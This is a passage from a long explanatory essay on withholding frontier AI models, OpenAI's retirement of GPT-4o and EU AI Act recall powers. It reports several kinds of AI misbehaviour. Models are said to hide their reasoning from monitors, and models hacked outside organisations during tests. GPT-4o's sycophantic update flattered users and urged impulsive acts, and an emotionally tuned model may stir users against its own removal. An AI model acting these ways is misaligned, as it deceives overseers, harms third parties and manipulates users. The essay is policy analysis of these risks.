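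Mills cites two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but she doesn't name them or say how many of their colleagues agree. She also gives no test results, so readers can't tell whether a model hid its reasoning in one run out of ten thousand or in most runs. According to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans should hear from the employees directly. That seems sensible when nobody outside the companies can check an alarming report.

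The companies don't dispute the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Later that day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg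 Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

Anthropic's pause is temporary and partial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes it as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse, and Anthropic had updated Fable and Mythos earlier in November. Employees discuss withholding models permanently, but neither company has announced plans to do so.

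### What a proof reveals about a model

Outsiders know these models mainly through what their owners have done with them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many other results depend on it. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

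Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library soon did so, certifying both the statement and the proof on 21 November, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version, but none of these reports mentions a similar endorsement of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

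The evidence for OpenAI's results is more mixed. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, so readers have to judge each manuscript separately.

Even a certified proof is little evidence of how the model found it. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards a promising approach, and that near the end it "far outpaced me". Outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or how much computing the work took. Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, though he called the timing "horrible" and rejected any cynical reading of it. The proof is correct whatever his motives, but it can't show whether Claude would do as well on the next problem.

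Announcing a result like this shows that a capability exists without letting anyone else use it. Other mathematicians can download the proof and build on it, but they can't give the model their own problems. Rival laboratories learn that the effort is worthwhile, so a company that never releases a model will still lose some of its lead by announcing what the model did. The company also decides which problems the model works on and when the public hears about the results. Alpöge wrote that he had messaged "Dario" about whether he could announce the proof, and that "there was a constraint to respect".

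Some results may be dangerous even if the model that produced them is never released. In late November, people speculated that the laboratories' models had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken certain encryption. Nobody had confirmed this, though Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A company that found such a weakness and kept it secret could use it to read other people's messages.

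### Protection and private advantage

Withholding a dangerous model prevents customers from misusing it, and the company doesn't have to rely on a filter that someone will eventually get past. If the model can also fool its monitors, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it is safe to sell. As with GPT-2, these are better reasons to delay a release than to rule it out forever, because rivals catch up. Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless those companies also agree to hold back, one company's refusal to release may protect the public for less than a year.

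The case against never releasing a model is that its developer keeps using it, especially for research that makes the next model better. Suppose two companies each make a month's progress every month, and one gets a private model that doubles its speed. A year later it is a year ahead. If its research also produces a better model after six months, doubling its speed again, the company makes 36 months of progress in that year and ends up two years ahead. Real research won't speed up so neatly, because experiments take computing power and time as well as ideas. But METR, whose researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR's researchers thought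 AI caused much of the increase.

Public release spreads some of this benefit to competitors, universities and hospitals. It also lets outsiders look for faults. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak because they could use the model, but nobody outside the company will find a fault in an internal model unless the developer gives them access. As the internal model improves, tests of the public one become a worse guide to what the company can do.

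*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer to a narrower question, whether laboratories would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of those 20 expected laboratories to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on things like company culture and government intervention.

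Their reasons were largely commercial. Twelve mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can rent to customers or use for its own research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Only six mentioned security or the danger of letting the technology spread. Ten pointed out that laboratories need revenue to satisfy their investors, which favours release. The sample of 25 is small and probably tilted towards people who take the subject seriously, since the team invited 182 researchers and found some participants through recommendations. But it shows that companies had reasons to keep such models for themselves before anyone called them too dangerous to release.

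Outsiders can't see whether a company is withholding a model to protect people or to get ahead. One way to tell is whether the company also limits its own use of the model. If it calls the model too dangerous for anyone else but runs it constantly for its own research, it is asking outsiders for a lot of trust.

### The people who would have benefited

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If an internal model could bring a cure forward by three years, people would die because the company kept the model from medical researchers, though nobody could identify them.

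Patients don't have a right to whatever a company has invented, and they belong to the public that withholding is meant to protect. Their claim is weaker than that of the hospital that lost Fable 5 in June, because they haven't lost anything they were using. But a general fear of misuse isn't a complete answer to their claim if the company could help them without handing over the model. Mills reports that some people favour keeping frontier intelligence inside the companies and offering outsiders products based on it in science, mathematics and other fields. A cancer institute could submit a question and get back a proposed drug target. Anthropic already offers a similar service for software flaws, with Mythos 5 running in the background.

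This would share some of the benefit at less risk, but the company would decide which questions get answered. It might turn down a request that competes with its own drug research, or favor customers who pay more. The same problem arose when Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview, but here it would affect whole fields of science and have no planned end. The longer the arrangement lasts, the stronger the case for having someone outside the company set the rules for access.

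### Is a model safe if it stays inside?

Anthropic's reply to Mills is correct, as the companies' own accidents show. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Claude hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and Meta's Muse hacked another after a contractor misconfigured a test. These accidents happened while the developers or their contractors were testing the models, and no customer had asked for them. The victims were as exposed as they would have been to a released model, and had less warning.

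These incidents mostly involved hacking tests, where developers encourage a model to break into things, so they may exaggerate the danger of ordinary office use. But a company that uses a model for its own research may give it access to code, computing power and the training of its successor, and an error in that work could pass into later models. Someone could also steal the weights. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Most were probably minor, but with so many, keeping a model inside the company may be less secure than it sounds.

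A company still has a reason not to release the model, because keeping it inside prevents misuse by customers. This matters a great deal if the model is good at hacking or biology. Keeping it inside does much less to stop the model from escaping its tests, thieves from stealing it, or the company from using it to pursue its own ambitions.

A company needs little authority to refuse to sell a model, but it needs more to run the model internally if doing so endangers people outside the company. If those people are to have a say, they need it before training or internal use begins, because the company may have been using the model for months by the time it decides whether to release it. Nobody can then take back what the company has learned from the model, or easily separate that knowledge from the models it builds next.

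### Moving the decision earlier

Legislators had already considered models kept inside companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to write safety and security protocols before they started training. It never became law, and its successor, SB 53, is milder. According to Anthropic, SB 53 requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

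In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the deployment of dangerous models. Amodei went further in a November essay, calling for compulsory outside testing and for companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. He would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined administrative process that avoids secret and arbitrary decisions.

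Such a power would probably face a weaker First Amendment objection than a review before release, because it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing anything. It would be harder to enforce, because customers notice when a model disappears but only insiders notice when training starts. Embedded evaluators could help if they got the access that Amodei and Altman promised. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would do them, and how anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

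Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. This directly addresses internal use as a source of power. A company could sell the model before it was allowed to use it to build the next one, the opposite of the order most of the interviewed researchers expected. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

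Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model to estimate that the longer waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. A fourteen-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime and improve the eventual training run. These are medians from a very uncertain forecast, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. The delay may well be a serious sacrifice for Anthropic and still give the rest of the world very little extra time.

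Outsiders can't check either measure. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original pretraining date, and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready to begin. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before the essay presented it as an act of caution. The 14-day rule exempts research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A promise like this has some value, since employees would notice if the company broke it, but it is hardly a substitute for a rule that someone else enforces.

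### A common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he proposes basing the limit partly on how well a model predicts text.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

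L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

A lower average loss per token (L) means better predictions. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. OpenAI measures this loss on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the levels at which new abilities appeared.

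| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later internal model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was hard to foresee which ability would appear where. This makes it hard to know where to put the limit. He expects more such abilities in the last range and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them, which is a good reason to put the first limit above that range. Developers could pass the limit once they had achieved something concrete, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

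Perplexity suits an early decision because a developer can track it during pretraining, before anyone uses the model, but it doesn't reflect gains from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have detected that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses OpenAI's private code.

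No other developer had agreed to the limit when The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) described it. Amodei had warned in September that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Even with that support, a limit agreed to by a few American companies would not bind a Chinese laboratory.

### Stopping

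If the companies can't control their strongest models, they could stop making stronger ones. Of these proposals, only this one would stop the companies' unreleased models from moving further ahead. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations on an international slowdown. If those fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

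Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. The argument about authoritarian states is strong against stopping alone, since he puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. It doesn't apply to a pause that China joins and others can verify. The benefits have to be weighed against the danger, and he and Lifland disagree about how large the danger is. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

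The third argument is therefore the most important. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. thezvi objects that he does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. Until Amodei says what evidence would change his mind, outsiders cannot tell whether the company should already have stopped.

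## GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026: withdrawing a model that people rely on

OpenAI upset people who used GPT-4o every day when it withdrew the model. The company had launched it in May 2024, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o and then, twice, the whole model. A government had ordered the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, but none ordered these, and OpenAI was probably free to make them. It is less clear what the company owed the people who depended on the model.

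### Three withdrawals

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

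The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day. Hardly anyone could have come to rely on the update by then, so there was no reason to give notice of its withdrawal.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) expresses surprise that there was no notice period. He explains that OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models by having GPT-5 choose for them. Business customers on the Enterprise plan could still use all the models for the time being, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

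The next day, after many complaints, Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman conceded OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of the model's qualities. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

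OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. The timing was unfortunate for users who thought of the model as a partner, because the next day was Valentine's Day. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

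That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people, though OpenAI may have used a different base. GPT-4o had also come back only for paying customers, so its share among people who could choose it must have been higher. Users who selected it didn't always get it, either. Wu recounts that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models during an emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because they couldn't count on getting it.

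### What the protesters said they had lost

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found that 13% described losing a work tool and 27% described an attachment to a companion, including 6% that described both. One user ran a creative business with the model as a partner and had lost the model without warning. Another had named the model Rui, and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

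Lai searched for posts about loss of choice using lists of phrases such as "no option" and "forced", and found 72 posts with explicit complaints, or about 5%. This is a serious undercount. When Lai compared the results with the researchers' own reading, the lists had caught only about 12% of the posts that the researchers put in this category, and 58% of what they caught was correct. Those figures imply that the researchers had found about 340 such posts, or 23% of the total, which makes loss of choice nearly as common a complaint as loss of a companion.

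Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and quality of response | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
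| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

Many posts gave two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. So far one person has checked how GPT-4o mini sorted a sample of 200 posts by reason. Agreement was moderate to good, so small differences in the table mean little.

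Neither study can show what GPT-4o's users in general thought, because people content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Also, just ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's sample. But the studies do show that the protesters were more varied than the popular picture of lonely people in love with a chatbot suggests, and that many objected to how OpenAI had made the change.

### What a provider owes people who rely on it

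Contract law gave most users little protection. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to discontinue a service if it gives advance notice and refunds any unused prepaid fees. But ChatGPT continued, so OpenAI could argue that it had only removed one option within a service. Consumers in the European Union have somewhat stronger rights under a 2019 directive on digital services. If a change makes a continuing service more than slightly worse for a customer, the provider generally has to give them reasonable advance notice, and the customer can cancel without charge within 30 days, though that is little help to someone who wants to keep the model. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the provider lets the customer keep the old version at no extra cost.

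A provider may have moral duties that its contract doesn't mention. A doctor is free to retire, but should warn patients and pass on their records, because the patients have arranged part of their lives around the practice with the doctor's encouragement. OpenAI isn't anyone's doctor, but it designed GPT-4o to be pleasant to talk to, charged for it, and made it the default for well over a year. In May 2025 it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It therefore had some responsibility for the reliance that followed.

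This responsibility does not extend to keeping a model from 2024 on sale forever. OpenAI was releasing a new model every few months, and keeping an old one available ties up expensive computers that could serve other customers. But users could reasonably expect the model not to disappear overnight, especially as OpenAI told VentureBeat in the same week that it would give software developers advance notice of any retirement.

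GitHub, a company that hosts computer code, retired the same model in a more ordinary way. It withdrew GPT-4o from its programming assistant the day before OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT, but it had announced the change three months earlier and recommended a specific replacement, according to GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025). OpenAI has since given longer notice too, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

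| Model and service | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in GitHub's Copilot Chat | 8 May 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

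Fifteen days is hardly "plenty of notice", particularly for the model whose users had objected most. Users had had some warning since August, because Altman had said he would watch GPT-4o's usage to decide how long to support it, but that didn't tell them when to finish a project. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business and education customers got seven weeks more, and could use GPT-4o until 3 April in the customised assistants they had built. OpenAI did not state a good reason for giving a company longer than a person who used the model to get through a depression.

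ChatGPT's users can download their conversations, and after the retirement their old chats continued on newer models. But exporting this data helps less than exporting a photo library would, because the conversations record what GPT-4o wrote, not how it would have answered the next question. A user can ask a new model to imitate the old transcripts, which may be good enough for a novelist but not for Rui's owner. A complete export would require publishing the weights, as the developers of Kimi K3 and other downloadable models do. In Wu's sample, only 3.5% of the posts that made a specific demand asked for this kind of long-term preservation or independent use.

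The replacement matters more. OpenAI had a good argument that GPT-5 was better on average, but some people can lose a lot even when the average improves. Someone who never writes code and liked the old model's jokes doesn't benefit from a model that writes better code. By January OpenAI had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models, which was a sensible response to the complaints. Before removing the old model, it could also have asked a sample of that model's regular users to do their usual tasks with the new one, published how many found it adequate, and learned from the others what to fix.

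People who depend on a model emotionally need more care than a notice in a blog post. One user in Lai's sample wished for "a chance to say goodbye", which a few weeks of overlap could easily have provided. A provider could also show the warning inside the conversation, explain what will change, and suggest people to contact for anyone who struggles with the loss. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI instead had GPT-4o write its own eulogy on stage, presumably as a joke, when some users were about to grieve the model.

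### When the model harms some of the people who want it

Some critics thought that OpenAI should have withdrawn GPT-4o sooner. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that his conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November, four of them over suicides. They accused OpenAI of releasing the model too early despite warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI has denied in court that it caused Raine's death.

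Days before it first removed GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company later counted lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. If a product contributes to even a few deaths, the enjoyment many others get from it may not justify keeping it on sale, at least if a safer product can do most of the same things.

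On this view, the protests are poor evidence that the model was good for people. The April 2025 update had already shown that users can like a version that treats them badly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. This argument has some merit, but it goes too far if it lets a company dismiss every satisfied customer as a victim. It also hardly applies to the user who had built a business around GPT-4o. Adults make many choices that others consider unhealthy, and most of the protesters could judge better than OpenAI whether the model helped them.

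OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the safety argument very well. It brought GPT-4o back within days, sold access to it for another six months, and kept offering it to developers through the API after the retirement. In its January announcement, it gave usage and better replacements as the reasons for retiring the model and did not mention danger. OpenAI should not have sold GPT-4o for so long if it thought the model was seriously harmful, and otherwise it could have given more than 15 days' notice.

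Abrupt removal may also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Willison quotes the researcher Casey Fiesler, who points out that someone already relying on the model for life advice could suffer a sudden loss if it changed without warning. Doctors often reduce a drug gradually when a patient has become dependent on it, even if they regret prescribing it. OpenAI could have done something similar by closing GPT-4o to new users and minors first, adding better responses to signs of crisis, and giving existing adult users a few months to switch. This would be too slow if the model were causing frequent, severe harm that safeguards couldn't prevent, but then OpenAI would need to publish evidence of that harm.

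### Accountability or market pressure?

Altman gave way to the protest of August 2025 in about a day. Accountability usually means that someone has a recognised right to demand an explanation and can do something if the answer is inadequate. OpenAI's users had no such right, even though they made the company change its mind. They could complain or cancel their subscriptions, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* links the model's return to the cancellations.

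Later events make market pressure the better explanation. Free users had lost the same model but did not get it back. In February 2026, the number of posts was the highest in the period Wu studied, but OpenAI still withdrew the model. By then it had improved its newer models and had less reason to fear losing customers.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Lai argues that many of GPT-4o's users could only complain, because they believed that their companion existed nowhere outside OpenAI's service. They had little bargaining power, since a company can safely ignore people who will probably keep paying.

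Protest still prompted OpenAI to explain itself more fully in January than in August, and may have contributed to the longer notice for o3. But it would be a bad way to decide which models stay. People whom GPT-4o had harmed were unlikely to campaign for its return, as were customers who would get faster service if OpenAI reused the computers that ran it. Demands for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions appeared in 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, slightly more than demands for access to the model. Wu proposes giving users a formal part in the process before a major change, so that the provider hears about the effects while it can still adjust its plans. A provider could publish the planned date and its reasons, collect objections, and answer the main ones in writing. Users would not have a veto, but they could contest the decision without having to organise a social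 media campaign.

### Keeping the weights

Anthropic made a broader promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025. It said it would keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The company said it wanted to be able to make past models available again, and acknowledged that retiring a model has drawbacks for users who value it and researchers who want to study it.

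The document also suggests, as its most speculative reason, that the models themselves might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic therefore promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a guide for users switching between models.

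A company that keeps a retired model's weights can bring the model back if it later decides that retiring it was a mistake, but users gain no right to have it back. Anthropic said it could not keep every old model running, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Bringing a model back also wouldn't undo the months that users had spent working differently or grieving. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its promise to keep the weights would probably end too, unless someone else had agreed to look after the files.

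OpenAI didn't say in its retirement notices what happens to GPT-4o's weights. Developers can still use a version from November 2024 through the API, but ChatGPT's users had been talking to later versions. OpenAI offered the latest of these to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest and removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. Wu found in August that OpenAI had never released a fixed copy of that version. People who want the GPT-4o they knew in 2025 can therefore get only an earlier version, even if they know how to use the API and are willing to pay for it.

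## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and other decisions by statute

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. In the months that followed, the Commission sent questions to dozens of companies, but there is no sign that it tried to remove a model from the market. By contrast, the US government had no clear statutory power to have Claude Fable 5 switched off, and no law made OpenAI consult anyone before it withdrew GPT-4o.

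### From an alert to an order

The Act's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU as a whole, for example its public health or security. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission explains that companies must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. They don't need its permission to release the model, so it will usually act after release.

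Suppose a company in Toronto sells a hosted model called Heron to businesses across the EU, and researchers in Delft find it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. They could report this to the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it has "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of members must agree, or 31 if all 60 seats are full, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can also act without one.

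The Commission would probably begin by asking for Heron's documentation and test results. Under Article 91, it can do this whenever it needs the information to assess whether the company is complying with the Act, even if it suspects no danger. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, test Heron if the documents don't settle the matter or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow its testers to ask for the weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that employees have. The testers can also make the company turn off logs that would show what they tested. OpenAI's outside assessors had no comparable access or powers in November. The Commission may appoint independent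 experts to do the testing, and the company can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

Suppose the tests confirm what the researchers found. Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce the risk, such as a better filter, if its evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the company restrict Heron's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers during it to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Most cases would probably end this way, because a new filter costs far less than losing the European market.

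Article 93 is oddly drafted because it applies the demanding standard only to the milder measure. For withdrawal or recall, it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", and doesn't require an evaluation first. On a literal reading, the Commission could take Heron off the market more easily than it could make the company add a filter. A court would probably reject that reading, since EU law requires such measures to be proportionate, but the company can't tell from the text how much the Commission would have to prove.

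Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product checks. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

If the company ignores the request, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, Heron's maker could owe €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, though it can see some only through outside lawyers and experts. The EU's Court of Justice can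 then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 provides for review of the fine but not of the request that led to it. A company can ordinarily ask the EU courts to annul a Commission act that binds it, if it sues within two months. A request probably counts as binding because a company can be fined for ignoring it, though the Commission might argue otherwise. Suing wouldn't automatically suspend the request, so Heron could stay off the market while the judges decided.

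All of this could easily take months, but in urgent cases the rules of procedure let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find, on a first look at the evidence (prima facie), that the company has broken the Act. Danger alone isn't enough, but the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad enough that the Commission could often find a breach.

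Issuing interim orders is the Commission's fastest power, and its legal basis may be weak. None of the Act's articles on alerts, information, evaluations, measures or fines mentions such orders. The Commission wrote the power into a procedural regulation with the approval of a committee of national governments, and the elected European Parliament didn't vote on it. A company facing an interim order could reasonably argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted.

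### What a recall could recall

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was closer to a recall than a withdrawal, as the AI Act uses those terms. Article 3 defines a withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall aims to get back, take out of service or disable a system that deployers already have. For a dangerous toy, a withdrawal would mean taking it off shop shelves, and a recall would mean asking parents to send it back.

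These definitions cover AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, whereas Article 93 concerns the model inside such a system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the definitions unchanged, so the Commission would have to apply them to models by analogy.

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw or recall it in the same way, by shutting off access. The distinction could still be useful, because the Commission could stop the company from taking new customers while giving existing ones a few months to find a replacement, which the hospitals that lost Fable 5 overnight did not have.

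With open weights, a withdrawal could mean taking down the file and asking download sites to do the same. Copies already downloaded would remain. The definition of a recall covers any measure "aiming to" bring a system back or disable it, so a company could perhaps comply by publishing a warning and asking users to delete their copies, though dangerous users would not do so. The definition also refers only to deployers, which under the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission could prevent the harm only by stopping publication, and at that point it might know little more than what the company had told it.

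The Act's power also covers only the EU market, so Heron's maker could leave Europe and keep selling the model everywhere else. Someone in São Paulo could still use it to grow the virus, which could then spread to Europe. A better filter might protect Europeans more than a withdrawal would, if the company used it worldwide.

### What the Commission has done so far

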